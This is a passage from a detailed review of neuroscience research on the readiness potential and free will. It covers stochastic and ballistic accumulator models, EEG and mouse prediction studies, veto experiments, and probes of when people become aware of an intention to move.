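To test the model, Schurger and colleagues had 16 people do 50 trials of Libet's task. The researchers chose the model's push, leak and threshold to match how long people waited before pressing a button. Most waits were short, with a long tail of slow trials, and the model reproduced this pattern closely. Without changing those values, they lined up the simulated trials at the moment each reached the threshold, averaged the activity leading up to it, and compared the result with the RP of the 14 people who had a measurable one. The two curves were nearly the same shape, with an *r*² of 0.96.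 This is better evidence than a direct fit to the RP would have been, because the values came from behaviour alone and nearby values fitted the RP less well.

The model simplifies what people do. Someone who waited a long time on one trial tended to wait a long time on the next, but the model treats each trial as independent. People also slightly preferred to move when the spot was in the lower half of the clock. Schurger and colleagues thought these habits were probably automatic but could not rule out a deliberate attempt to look random.

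In the model, the decision to move now is made when *x* crosses the threshold. Schurger and colleagues compare this to tipping the first in a row of dominoes, because the movement can still be stopped, just as the last domino can be saved by quickly removing the one before it. They place the crossing about 150 milliseconds before the button press, or roughly 100 milliseconds before the muscle becomes active. Their participants' average W was 152 milliseconds before the press. They conclude that people don't feel the urge any earlier because the brain has not yet decided.

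If so, the feeling of deciding comes at about the right time. But Schurger and colleagues assumed the time of the threshold crossing rather than estimating it with the model. They chose 150 milliseconds before movement because the activity over the two sides of the brain was diverging fastest then, and other research had found a sudden rise in the excitability of the motor cortex at that point. Crossings at 100 or 200 milliseconds also fitted well. The match with W is also less impressive than it looks, because W can shift by 100 milliseconds depending on how people learn to use the clock.

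The model also casts doubt on Libet's gap. It produces a curve that fades gradually into the past, and Schurger and colleagues argue in their 2021 article that there is no principled way to say when such a curve begins. They add that some experiments have found a straighter ramp, for which an onset would make sense, and that nobody yet knows what determines the shape.

### Clicks at random moments

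If *x* is always fluctuating, it should often come close to the threshold without crossing it. Someone who has to respond to a sudden signal at such a moment should be quick, because *x* is already near the threshold. The early-decision account does not predict an RP-like build-up before an unpredictable signal.

Schurger and colleagues tested this in 2012 with a version of the task called Libetus interruptus. Fifteen of the 16 people did 150 more trials, with a click scheduled at a random time in each. If the click came before they had moved, they pressed the button as fast as they could. In the 13 of them who had a measurable RP, the voltage near the top of the head during the half second before the click was more negative for the fastest third of these responses than for the slowest third.

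A few fast responses might have come from people who were about to press anyway. Participants said "coincidence" when this happened, and Schurger and colleagues removed those trials, about 4 per cent of the total. People might also have become readier as a trial went on, but fast and slow responses were equally common early and late in the trial. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that the brain starts and abandons preparation several times in a trial. Schurger and colleagues reply that this is essentially their own proposal, with "preparation" in place of "fluctuation". The reply is fair on the question of timing, because preparation that the brain regularly abandons is not a commitment.

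The experiment shows that a slow negative voltage can come before a movement that the person had not begun to prepare, and that this voltage is associated with a faster response. This does not establish that the same voltage determines when people move if nothing interrupts them. General alertness, for example, might speed up responses to a click without affecting spontaneous presses. Schurger and colleagues wrote that the RP could reflect spontaneous activity but that they had not proved it does.

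### The push and the noise

Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, object to the many later summaries that describe the model as one in which random noise determines when people move, because this leaves out the push, *I*. When they set *I* to 0 and lowered the threshold to compensate, the model still produced a realistic RP, but its waiting times no longer resembled those of real people.

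They also simulated 10,000 trials with the original settings and added up each of the two inputs until the threshold was crossed. On average, the push contributed 0.7, which takes about six seconds at 0.11 per second, and the noise contributed nothing. They compare the push to a strong person leaning on a stuck door and the noise to a weak person who rattles it, so that it finally opens.

But this comparison of totals understates the effect of the noise, because noise that raises *x* as often as it lowers it adds up to about zero on average, however much it matters. With the 2012 settings, *x* never reaches the threshold without the noise, and the noise accounts for all the variation in when it does. The better criticism is of the common description of the model, in which the push first brings *x* near the threshold and the noise then carries it across. In the simulations, 53 per cent of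 trials had ended by five seconds, when *x* would on average still have been levelling off.

The noise matters less in a later version of the model. *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (Schurger, 2018) uses random input that is itself autocorrelated, as brain activity is. Bogler and colleagues point out that the settings are now *I* = 0.1, *k* = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.1256. Without noise, *x* would approach 0.1/0.6 = 0.167 and cross the threshold after about 2.3 seconds. The noise in this version makes the movement earlier or later, but the movement would happen without it.

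This matters for conscious intentions because the push, which keeps *x* near the threshold, could come from the participants' distal intention to move. Noise would then determine only when they move, and they had no preference about that. Bogler and colleagues go further and suggest that the push might be the gradual build-up of the intention itself, which would make it unclear whether to call the decision early or late.

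They also question what "random" means here. A model treats whatever its equations leave out as noise. The fluctuations might be random in themselves, or they might have definite causes that nobody has measured, such as a passing thought about the clock. The model could fit the data well in either case.

### Rival models

Bogler and colleagues showed that a model with no fluctuations during the trial can do nearly as well. Other psychologists had developed this model, the linear ballistic accumulator, for perception. Each trial begins with a random starting level and a random slope, and the level rises in a straight line to the threshold. In their simulation, the starting level ranges from 0 to 4,000 and the threshold is 6,000. The starting level and slope completely determine when a trial ends, so a trial that starts at 2,000 and rises by 1 at each step will end after 4,000 steps.

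Straight lines can produce a curved RP when averaged because steep lines come from short trials, which drop out of the average further back from the movement. The average slope is therefore steep near the movement and shallower before it. The ballistic model also produces the long tail of waiting times, and it predicts faster responses to a click when the line is near the threshold. So the shape of the averaged RP, the waiting times and the click experiment can't distinguish a stochastic accumulator from a ballistic one.

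Bogler and colleagues call the ballistic model an early-decision model, but it differs from Libet's version because it fixes the time of the movement when the trial begins, usually several seconds before the RP. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) point out in *Probing for intentions* that neither accumulator has any special event at the onset of the RP, where the traditional view places the start of preparation or an unconscious decision.

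A third alternative explains the RP by slow waves in the voltage of the cortex, without accumulation. Schmidt and colleagues proposed in 2016 that people are more likely to start a movement while the wave over the motor areas is going negative. Averaging the voltage before many movements would therefore preserve that part of the wave and produce an RP. The wave makes a movement more likely but does not build towards one, so some movements should start while the voltage is going positive. Like the stochastic accumulator, this is a late-decision account.

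Recordings of single trials could distinguish between the three accounts, because the ballistic model predicts straight rises, the stochastic accumulator predicts irregular ones, and the traditional account predicts an RP before every movement. But Schurger and colleagues estimate in their 2021 article that EEG noise is about ten times as large as the RP. Attempts to detect an RP in real time have predicted movements only modestly better than chance. When a detector finds an apparent RP that no movement follows, nobody can tell whether it was a real RP or noise with a similar shape.

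Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, had people wait for a target to appear. In some blocks they could skip the wait whenever they liked, and in others they skipped when told to. The EEG became more similar from trial to trial before both kinds of skip, but more so before the self-initiated ones. The stochastic accumulator model could reproduce this once the researchers also assumed that its noise shrinks before a self-initiated action. The result suggests that something consistent happens before people act on their own, and it is hard to explain with a model in which the noise stays the same.

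Gavenas and colleagues modelled an experiment in which people reported, when interrupted by a tone, whether they had been preparing to move. They concluded that stochastic accumulation explained the reports best, provided people can sense some of the accumulating activity when asked.

Another test would line up the recordings at the start of each trial. With the 2012 settings, the push alone takes *x* nearly two thirds of the way to 0.22 in the first two seconds. Bogler and colleagues argue that if the model is right, brain recordings should show a similar rise at the start of every trial, and ask where it is.

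### Comparing movements with waiting

All of these fits use data from trials that ended in a movement. Testing whether the early signal predicts movement also requires trials without movement. In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, a 2026 preprint in *eLife*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues designed an experiment to provide them.

Fifteen people looked at photographs of nature. Before each one, a word told them whether they would advance to the next picture themselves, by pressing a button whenever they liked, or whether it would change automatically. The computer drew the automatic viewing times from the person's recent button-press times, so people waited about as long for the next picture in both conditions and could anticipate it equally. Each person did between 350 and 1,400 trials.

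Jeay-Bizot and colleagues then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to use half a second of EEG to tell the two kinds of trial apart. They moved this window along the recording in small steps. They scored the classifier by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen button-press trial above a randomly chosen automatic one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score averaged 0.87 just after the press.

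Before the press, the classifier did much worse than the average voltage would suggest. The usual slow negative shift was there, but the two kinds of trial became distinguishable only later. Exactly how much later depends on how one judges when a curve begins to rise:

| Way of judging the onset | Average voltage departs from baseline | Classifier begins to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| By eye | 1,130 ms before the press | 440 ms before |
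| By 90 per cent of the area under the curve | 770 ms before | 340 ms before |
| By statistical test | 530 ms before | 100 ms before |

The main figure of 100 milliseconds comes from the statistical test. Much of the slow rise in the average score comes from a few participants whose trials the classifier could separate early. For the typical participant, the classifier became reliable at about the time of the press. Whichever method one uses, the classifier lags the average voltage by more than 400 milliseconds.

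The voltage also drifted negative before the picture changed automatically, when people had no movement to make. Judging by eye, this drift began about a second before the change. Some of what looks like preparation to move may therefore be anticipation of what comes next.

### The problem with an earlier baseline

Most earlier attempts to predict movements from brain activity had no such comparison. Instead, researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the last moments before a movement from an earlier part of the same trial. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues applied this method to their own recordings, with the period from 3 to 2.5 seconds before the press as the baseline. The press then appeared predictable one to two seconds earlier than when they used the automatic trials for comparison.

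They then gave the classifier simulated noise that contained no information about movement. The comparison with automatic trials correctly gave a score of about 0.5 throughout, but the comparison with a baseline again seemed to show early prediction. This happens because a slowly wandering signal will probably have moved some distance after two or three seconds. Subtracting the voltage in an early baseline brings all the trials together at that point, and they spread out again afterwards. A classifier can then learn to tell early signals from late ones without learning anything about movement.

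The simulations show that a comparison with a baseline can suggest early prediction where none exists, which weakens any study that relied on such a comparison. It is less certain that the early RP contains no information about the coming movement, as the two sets of reviewers' comments that *eLife* published with the preprint show.

The main objection is that Jeay-Bizot and colleagues conclude there was no earlier signal because they didn't detect one. The sample of fifteen people was small, and a classifier that catches the large signals around a movement may still miss faint ones half a second earlier. There are also hints of an earlier signal, since the average score was already somewhat above 0.5 before the last 100 milliseconds, and the voltages in the two conditions seemed to diverge from about 500 milliseconds before the press. One reviewer suspected that the way the team processed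 the recordings had added noise.

The reviewers also pointed out that the score for 100 milliseconds before the press comes from a window that starts 600 milliseconds before it, so earlier activity may have contributed. However, windows that ended earlier contained most of the same data and gave weaker results, so the improvement must come partly from the last few hundred milliseconds. Narrower windows would still show more precisely when the change occurs.

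Another objection is that the experiment compared a condition that ended in a movement with one that did not, so the result is about movement rather than intention. It does not show when people formed an intention to press or whether they were aware of it.

A real absence of an early signal would also be a problem for the stochastic accumulator. Half a second before a crossing, *x* must already be fairly close to the threshold, whereas at a random moment in an automatic trial it could be anywhere. Given a clean enough recording, a classifier should distinguish the two before the crossing. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues did not simulate this case, because their simulated trials had identical statistics in both conditions. The late onset therefore probably reflects noise in the EEG as well as a late decision. It does count against the claim that the RP, as recorded at the scalp, shows the brain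 committing to a movement a second ahead.

### Predictions several seconds ahead in mice

Recordings from inside the brain are much less noisy, and in mice they have allowed far earlier predictions. Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues, in *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* (2022), trained six thirsty mice to pull a lever for water without a signal to start. A camera recorded activity across the cortex using calcium imaging, in which active nerve cells glow. Over months, the mice made hundreds or thousands of pulls, far more than researchers could ask of a person in a laboratory.

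A classifier compared one-second stretches before a pull with stretches centred at least three seconds from any pull. In single sessions, it began to perform better than chance an average of 3 to 7 seconds before the pull, depending on the mouse. Summarising their results, Mitelut and colleagues say they could predict pulls 3 to 5 seconds ahead, and sometimes earlier.

These figures depend a good deal on the analysis. A mouse often pulled the lever repeatedly, and each pull left traces in the recording that could help the classifier predict the next one. When Mitelut and colleagues kept only pulls that followed at least 15 seconds without one, the earliest prediction fell to between 1.6 and 3.1 seconds before the pull. This restriction also forced them to combine trials from different days, which by itself made prediction harder. When they smoothed the recordings to keep only slow changes,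 the earliest prediction returned to 3 seconds or more before the pull for every mouse.

The comparison in *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* was better than an early baseline in the same trial, but it did not match the two kinds of stretch as closely as the slideshow did. For example, the mice tended to move less before a pull, so the classifier may partly have detected stillness. They also had to wait three seconds between pulls to earn water, and four of the six learned this, so some of the predictive activity could reflect timing. Editors at *eLife*, evaluating an earlier version of the paper, praised the range of methods but questioned how far the findings were specific to voluntary action.

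*A brain-wide, trial- and time-dependent deterministic drive for self-initiated action decisions*, an October 2025 preprint, provides more direct evidence about the build-up. It reports recordings of single neurons in eight areas of the mouse brain. Activity in every area predicted when the mouse would act, up to several seconds ahead. This activity was best described as a deterministic drive that started at a different level and rose at a different rate in each trial, and that accelerated as the trial went on. Noise made the timing more variable, but the drive alone was enough to trigger the action.

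This is close to the ballistic accumulator, except that the line bends upwards. It conflicts with the 2012 settings of the stochastic accumulator, where the push alone never reaches the threshold, but fits better with the 2018 settings, where it does. In that respect, the disagreement is over how much the noise contributes.

Other recordings in mice suggest the opposite. *Inter-regional neural dynamics underlying self-paced action decisions* (Elbaz et al., 2024), a conference abstract, compares actions that mice started in their own time with actions in response to a cue. In preliminary results, predictions of the movement improved as it approached, and Elbaz et al. take this to favour stochastic models. This is weak evidence, because when recordings are noisy, predictions from a straight ramp would also improve the longer it was observed.

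Some ramps in mice seem to act as timers. In *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* (2025), mice had to learn how long to wait after a cue before a lick would earn a reward. The researchers disturbed activity in the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and concluded that the two together generate ramping activity that works as an adjustable timer. People in Libet's task have no such cue or interval to learn, but they do know when each trial begins, and the slideshow participants were asked to wait about three seconds without counting.

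### Why predictability is not commitment

Even a perfect version of the mouse result would not show that the brain had decided several seconds ahead. Anyone who knows that a colleague usually has lunch at one o'clock can predict at half past twelve that she will soon leave her desk, even though she may not have thought about it yet. The prediction is good because her habits and growing hunger make leaving likely, but they do not commit her to it, and she may stay if her phone rings at five to one.

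The stochastic accumulator illustrates the same point numerically. Suppose an observer could read *x* directly in the model with its 2012 settings. At the start of a trial, when *x* is 0, the chance of a movement within the next second is about 1 per cent. When *x* is 0.22, the chance is about 40 per cent, and when it is 0.28, about 80 per cent. The observer could predict movements far better than chance, even though the model is designed to commit to a movement only when *x* reaches 0.298.

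However, that version of the model could not explain the earliest predictions in mice. After five seconds, the correlation of *x* with its earlier value has fallen to 0.08, so an observer could predict little from the earlier value. Something slower must influence the mice, such as growing thirst, the learned delay, or a drive of the kind described in the 2025 preprint. Any of these could make a pull likely several seconds in advance and still leave the mouse able to do something else.

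Even the ballistic accumulator is compatible with this. Its equations fix the time of the movement at the start of the trial only because they leave out anything that might interrupt it. Similarly, one can calculate when a kettle will boil from its temperature and the heat of the flame, even though someone could turn off the gas before then.

Conversely, even if scalp recordings can't predict a movement until the last 100 milliseconds, the brain might have committed to it earlier, in cells whose activity the electrodes can't pick up. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to commitments that EEG can detect.

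To find out when the brain is committed to a movement, researchers have to intervene and see whether the movement still happens. Monakhov, Wojaczynski and Medina (2026), in *Self-timed movement initiation requires rapid sequential coordination of circuits*, did this in mice that had learned to start a movement at a precise time without a signal. They used flashes of light to briefly silence particular groups of nerve cells, and found that the movement depended on cells in the prefrontal cortex and then the cerebellum becoming active in rapid succession. This favours a late trigger, at least for a movement that the animal has learned to time. In people, researchers can instead ask participants to stop the movement.

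## Interrupting people before they move

Researchers can signal people to stop while they are preparing to move, to test whether they can still cancel the movement. Researchers can also use a signal to ask people what they were about to do. People then report on the present moment, so they don't have to recall the time on a clock or remember an intention after a movement that may have changed their memory of it.

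Interrupting people also lets researchers study intentions that never become movements, which movement-locked averaging leaves out. If a tone stops someone who was about to press a button, the trial stays in the data, and researchers can compare brain activity before that tone with activity before a tone that sounded when the person had no intention of moving.

### A gap in the tones

In 2008, Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett asked people to move whenever they liked while tones sounded at random. If they already intended to move when they heard a tone, they had to cancel the movement. Otherwise, they ignored the tone.

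Matsuhashi and Hallett measured how long before the next movement each tone came and looked for a gap, so nobody had to report a time. A tone that people ignored could come at any time before the next movement. If people were intending to move when a tone sounded, they cancelled the movement, so these tones are missing from the last second or so before movements. Tones appear again only in the final moment before a movement, when it was too late to stop.

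Huang and colleagues estimate that people could first detect an intention 1,420 milliseconds before the movement, at the early edge of the gap. This is more than a second earlier than Libet's W. The late edge, about 130 milliseconds beforehand, is the estimated point of no return, the last moment when a person can still cancel the movement.

Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2016), in *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act*, had the same people use both methods, and the tones again gave an earlier time than the clock. They argue that both methods measure the same intention, with the tones detecting it when people can report it if asked, and the clock detecting it later, when they can report it on their own. Matsuhashi and Hallett similarly suggested that preparation crosses a low threshold for noticing it on request and later a higher one for noticing it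 unprompted.

The early time may be partly an artefact, because the method assumes that people can check for an intention instantly. Gavenas and colleagues point out that if checking takes 300 milliseconds, the estimate will be 300 milliseconds too early. Suppose a tone sounds 1.4 seconds before someone would have moved, and their intention forms 1.1 seconds before. By the time they finish checking, the intention exists, so they cancel the movement. Researchers would then wrongly conclude that the intention was already there when the tone sounded.

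Tones can also affect when people move. In *Probing for Intentions: Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time*, Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2019) tested people with and without tones, and with and without having to report their intentions. The 16 people in the analysis moved about 300 milliseconds sooner on average when there were tones, although their brain activity before the movement looked the same. The tones might have pushed fluctuating activity over the threshold for moving, or people might have hurried to act before a tone could stop them. Having to report an intention, however, made the RP smaller. The clock method has the same problem, because it requires people to watch for an urge on every trial.

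### A game against the computer

Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues interrupted people to test whether they could still stop moving once the RP had begun. Their 2016 experiment was a game against a brain–computer interface, a system that reads brain signals and reacts to them in real time. According to *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, each of the ten participants had a button on the floor and a light on a screen. They won a point for pressing the button while the light was green and lost one for pressing it after the light turned red. They could press whenever they liked after about two seconds, according to the review *Free Will and Neuroscience*.

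At first the light turned red at random times. The researchers used the EEG from this stage to train a classifier to predict presses. For the rest of the game, the computer turned the light red when the classifier predicted a press, with the aim of stopping the person before they pressed. Electrodes on the calf recorded when the muscle became active.

People won about two thirds of the trials when the light changed at random, but only about a third once the computer was reading their EEG. In about 20 per cent of these later trials, they pressed the button after the light turned red. In about 15 per cent, their calf muscle became active but they stopped before pressing. In the remaining trials, the light turned red and they made no visible attempt to move.

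In the trials without any movement, the person may have cancelled a press, or the computer may have raised a false alarm. To help distinguish these, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues had the computer leave the light green until the person pressed on 40 per cent of trials in the later stages, and only record when it would have turned the light red. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. But when the light did turn red that early, people hardly ever went on to move. If the early predictions had picked up real preparation, people must have been cancelling it.

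This comparison is not enough, because a silent prediction could also be a false alarm that happened to come before a press. The researchers therefore looked for a second sign of preparation. Certain rhythms in the EEG weaken before and during a movement, and this weakening has a different source in the brain from the RP. In the trials without movement, the rhythms had weakened by the time the computer turned the light red, but they had not when the light turned red at random in the first stage. This suggests that at least some of the trials without movement were probably cancelled presses.

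The result counts against the idea that the start of the RP commits a person to moving, because the RP begins more than a second before the movement and people could stop until about 200 milliseconds before it. John-Dylan Haynes, one of the researchers, once took early brain signals as evidence that the brain can decide unconsciously before a person believes they are deciding. In the abstract of a 2022 talk to the Neurophilosophy of Free Will Consortium, he gave two reasons for changing his mind, this finding and the stochastic accumulator.

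These two reasons lead to different accounts of the cancelled presses. Perhaps the brain had decided to move and then reversed the decision when the light turned red. Or perhaps it had not yet decided, and the classifier had detected a fluctuation that would often have grown into a movement. The game's results fit both accounts, because either way the person sees a red light and stays still.

*Suppress Me if You Can* used neurofeedback to test whether people can move without an RP. Participants saw the size of their RP after every movement and tried to find a way of moving that kept it small. There was no evidence that they could. This might mean that the RP is an involuntary part of voluntary movement. But the RP in a single trial is mostly obscured by noise, so the feedback may have been too unreliable for anyone to learn from.

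### The point of no return

The 200-millisecond figure is an average with a gradual transition around it, and the true limit probably varies from one movement to the next. It also applies only to starting a movement. The people who stopped after their calf muscle became active could no longer avoid starting, but they could still avoid pressing the button.

Other experiments have found the same thing with hand movements. In *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control*, people sometimes had to stop a movement when they saw a signal, while sensors recorded the force they applied. When the force dropped only a little, they could still hold the movement back, but once it fell below a certain level, the movement always followed. So the last chance to stop may come after the muscles have begun to act.

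The limit also depends on the task. In the typing experiment by Huang and colleagues, people sometimes heard the tone and typed their next word anyway, in the space meant for a yes or no. The researchers used these slips to make a rough estimate of the point of no return, 600 to 800 milliseconds. The participants were not trying to stop as fast as they could, and a practised typist may start a whole word as a single unit.

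More importantly, the point of no return measures how late a signal can arrive and still prevent the movement, and people take time to react to a signal. Suppose a red light takes 150 milliseconds to affect whatever process can stop the foot. A light that comes on 200 milliseconds before the muscle becomes active then takes effect only 50 milliseconds before. The late-decision account depends on when the brain commits to the movement, which may therefore be considerably later than 200 milliseconds beforehand.

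### What remains of the veto

Schultze-Kraft and colleagues showed that people can cancel a movement after the RP has begun, as Libet's proposal of a conscious veto requires. But the people in their game stopped in response to a red light, whereas Libet's veto happens without an external prompt.

Schurger and colleagues object in their 2021 article that Libet's window for a veto opens at about 200 milliseconds, just when people can no longer stop. This comparison is not quite fair to Libet, because people who change their own minds don't have to react to a light. If the 150 milliseconds in the example above is about right, they could still stop until 50 milliseconds before the muscle becomes active. Even so, the average W in the meta-analysis, 122 milliseconds before the movement, would leave only about 70 milliseconds to notice an urge and decide against it. People would have much more time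 if they can detect their intentions a second or more ahead, as the experiments with tones suggest, but those experiments show this only for people who have just heard a tone.

The more common objection is that deciding to stop is also a decision with causes in the brain. The blog post *New paper on “free won’t” and its relevance to “free will”* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016), which discusses the Berlin experiment, argues that deciding not to do something is not substantively different from deciding to do it, and that brain scans might predict both. Schurger and colleagues cite studies in which an RP also came before decisions to veto. If an RP shows that the brain begins an action unconsciously, as Libet reasoned, then the brain begins a veto unconsciously too.

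Libet had no good answer to this, because he needed the veto to be an exception. Reimer, in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?*, describes Libet's veto as an immaterial power that blocks brain processes, and notes that many critics rejected it for that reason. The objection has less force against a veto that is itself a brain process. If an RP before a movement does not show that the brain has already decided to move, an RP before a veto does not show that it has already decided to stop.

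People sometimes stop themselves from acting on an urge, such as the urge to hit someone. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* describes how Libet's veto would preserve some moral responsibility in cases like this. It adds that doing the right thing often requires taking an action, which a veto cannot initiate.

### Do people notice the readiness potential?

Interruption can also test whether the RP has anything to do with awareness. If it does, it should be larger before tones that find people preparing to move than before tones that do not. Experiments have given conflicting answers:

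| Experiment | What people did | Was the RP related to reports of an intention? |
|---|---|---|
| Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues, 2019 | Moved at once if the tone found them preparing | Yes |
| Schultze-Kraft and colleagues, 2020 | Reported when a computer had detected an RP or its absence | Yes |
| Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues, 2023 | Reported with the hand they were not using for the task | No |
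| Gavenas and colleagues, 2025 | Stopped, then answered a question | No |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | Broke off typing and answered a question | Yes |

Gavenas and colleagues think they can explain the two earliest results. In the 2019 experiment, people who moved after the tone might have been reporting that they were preparing, or they might have been too close to moving to stop. Both kinds of trial counted as "preparing", and a movement only a fifth of a second away will have a large RP before it. Computers usually detect an RP only in its later stages, so the tones in the 2020 experiment probably came late as well.

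To separate these cases, Gavenas and colleagues had 24 students wait about three seconds in each trial and then press the space bar whenever they felt like it. If they heard a tone first, they had to stop. One second after the tone, a question on the screen asked whether they had been preparing to move when it sounded. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" with the other hand. If the students pressed the space bar within 200 milliseconds after the tone, the researchers assumed it was too late for them to stop the movement.

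Such unstoppable movements followed 24 per cent of the tones. The students answered "yes" after 27 per cent, "no" after 40 per cent, and "unsure" after 9 per cent. Four students had no visible RP, so the researchers left them out of the EEG analysis and compared the last 250 milliseconds before the tone in the other 20.

The RP was clear before the unstoppable movements, but it did not differ between trials where people said they had been preparing and trials where they said they had not. The Bayes factor was 0.091, meaning that the data were about 11 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one (1/0.091 ≈ 11). When the researchers counted the unstoppable movements as "preparing", as the 2019 experiment had in effect done, the RP was larger before "preparing" trials.

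This is a good explanation of the earlier finding, but it also predicts that the "preparing" trials should differ from the unstoppable ones, and the evidence for that difference was weak (Bayes factor 1.6). Each student gave about 20 "yes" answers on average, so the experiment could have missed a small difference.

In recordings from 26 of their typists, Huang and colleagues later found a difference again. Over the second before the tone, a signal resembling the readiness potential was about half a standard deviation stronger when people said they had been about to type another word. The researchers conclude that people's sense of what they are about to do comes at least partly from a direct readout of the brain's preparation, and is not just a story they make up after acting.

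However, the typists had to think of a word before they could type it, so "yes" may often have meant only that they had a word ready, not that they intended to type it right then. The signal was also strongest further forward on the head than an ordinary RP, and it was larger before the tones than before words that people typed without interruption. If the tones had come at random stages of ordinary preparation, averaging should have made the signal smaller. The researchers suggest that tones were more likely to fall in long pauses, when RPs tend to be larger. The result is strong evidence that people's answers track something in the brain, but weaker evidence that what they track is preparation to move.

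### Answering from what happens next

The students in the experiment by Gavenas and colleagues seemed able to say whether they had been preparing, even though the RP before the tone was the same whether they answered "yes" or "no". The researchers simulated several ways this could happen. On the traditional account, an unconscious decision starts the build-up, and people say "yes" if the tone comes after that decision. This predicts a larger RP before "yes" answers. A stochastic accumulator predicts the same if people judge by how high the signal is when the tone sounds, because a high signal has usually been rising.

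The stochastic accumulator matched the recordings only when people's answers depended on what the signal did after the tone. In this version, the tone prompts people to consult the signal, and they say they were preparing to move if it rises over the next 200 milliseconds. Whether a stochastic accumulator rises or falls over such a short time depends mostly on new noise, so the activity before the tone is about the same for both answers. A ballistic accumulator still predicts a difference in that earlier activity, because a line that rises steeply after the tone also rose steeply before it. The 2018 version of the stochastic accumulator, whose input is autocorrelated, predicts a difference too.

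If this model is right, people asked about the moment of the tone answer with information from just after it. Someone who says they were already preparing would be describing a real signal, but its rise may have begun after the tone, so they would be wrong about when it occurred.

The evidence for the model is indirect. The model predicts that the EEG will differ between "yes" and "no" answers just after the tone, in line with the rise or fall of the signal. Gavenas and colleagues did not see this difference, perhaps because the brain's response to the tone hid it. They also found that all their models could match the recordings if the answers were unrelated to the RP, and they think this is the more likely explanation.

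Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the answers may instead come from the beta rhythm, a faster oscillation over the motor areas that weakens as people prepare to move. This is plausible, but there is little firm evidence for it. In the data from Gavenas and colleagues, the slower part of the beta rhythm was weaker before "yes" answers. The difference was significant in a conventional test, but the Bayes factor of 0.71 slightly favoured no difference. Huang and colleagues found a similar but non-significant tendency.

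*Tuning into the brain* instead argues that the RP is a source, and sometimes a trigger, of these reports. It combines five experiments that the same researchers had already published, and argues that the RP is one of the last stages of brain processing before a movement, which would make it useful evidence that a movement is coming.

The two views partly overlap. Gavenas and colleagues deny that the early RP reflects awareness, but they accept that an RP precedes movements people can no longer stop. People who watch for an urge on every trial may well notice this late activity. Both views also imply that people put together their reports of an intention from available signals, so the reported time need not match when the intention began.

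### Measuring an intention or prompting one

When asked whether they had been about to move, the students said "no" more often than "yes", so the tone does not create an intention every time it sounds. They were also more likely to say "yes" the later the tone came in the trial, as we would expect if they were reporting real preparation.

But they could have produced the same pattern by guessing. The instructions told them to wait about three seconds, so someone who hears a tone after four seconds can reasonably infer from the delay that they must have been intending to press. Researchers could test for this by misleading people about how much time has passed and seeing whether their answers change.

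The typing experiment has a similar weakness. Huang and colleagues dated the intention to the point where people became as likely to say "yes" as "no". This was 1,081 milliseconds before the estimated start of the next word in their first experiment and 1,295 in their second. Adjusting for possible bias moved both estimates to about 1.8 seconds. But the answers depended only loosely on time. In the second experiment, the average "yes" came 1,096 milliseconds before the word and the average "no" 1,435 milliseconds before. The midpoint is 1,266, close to the reported 1,295. People who simply tended to say "yes" half the time would give much the same result, so the figure may partly reflect when the researchers chose to sound the tones. The start of the word is also an estimate, since the tone interrupted it.

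The best evidence that the typists were already preparing to type before the tone comes from the words they reported. After answering "yes", they said which word they had been about to type. Touch-typists use a fixed hand for each letter, so Huang and colleagues could check whether the brain had been preparing the correct hand before the tone. They found a small lateralized signal that suggested it had. They call this modest evidence, and it became weaker when they reanalysed 20 of the participants with a different electrical reference. If the finding holds up, the preparation began before the question, so the question cannot have created it.

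Even then, the typists may not have been aware of what they were preparing until the tone prompted them to check. Similarly, someone absorbed in a book may realise they are thirsty only when a friend offers them a drink. Their body already needed water, but it is much less clear whether they felt thirsty before the offer.

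## Choosing between options, with and without reasons

Libet's students knew in advance which movement to make, so they decided only when to make it. A goalkeeper facing a penalty has to dive when the ball is kicked, and decides only which way to go. Most decisions people care about are like the goalkeeper's in that they are mainly about which option to choose.

A general build-up before movement, such as the early RP, does not show which option a person will choose. To study that, researchers look for brain activity that differs between the options before the person reports having chosen.

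### Left or right

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to look for such activity. fMRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, which lag a few seconds behind nerve cell activity. It is much slower than EEG but far better at showing where in the brain something happens.

People lay in the scanner and watched a letter that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger. They then picked the letter that had been on the screen when they decided which button to press. On average they pressed about 22 seconds into the trial, and they nearly always reported making the decision in the second before the press.

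Soon and colleagues tested 36 people beforehand and selected 14 for scanning because they used the two buttons about equally often without being told to. They later dropped one who had favoured the right button in the scanner and another whose reports suggested that many of her presses weren't spontaneous.

For each of the remaining 12, the researchers trained a classifier on nine five-minute runs to tell left from right, then tested it on a tenth. Activity in two regions predicted the choice of button 7 seconds before the reported decision. One was the frontopolar cortex, just behind the forehead, and the other was part of the parietal cortex near the midline. Because the scanner's signal lags behind brain activity, the activity may have come up to 10 seconds before the decision. Neither region became more active overall, and the two choices differed only in the fine pattern of activity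 within each region.

This experiment avoids the main objection to Libet's clock, because an error of a few hundred milliseconds hardly matters when the lead is 7 seconds. People also don't seem to have chosen a button early and then waited. If they had, the motor cortex would probably have begun to prepare the chosen hand, but it held no information about the choice until around the time of the press.

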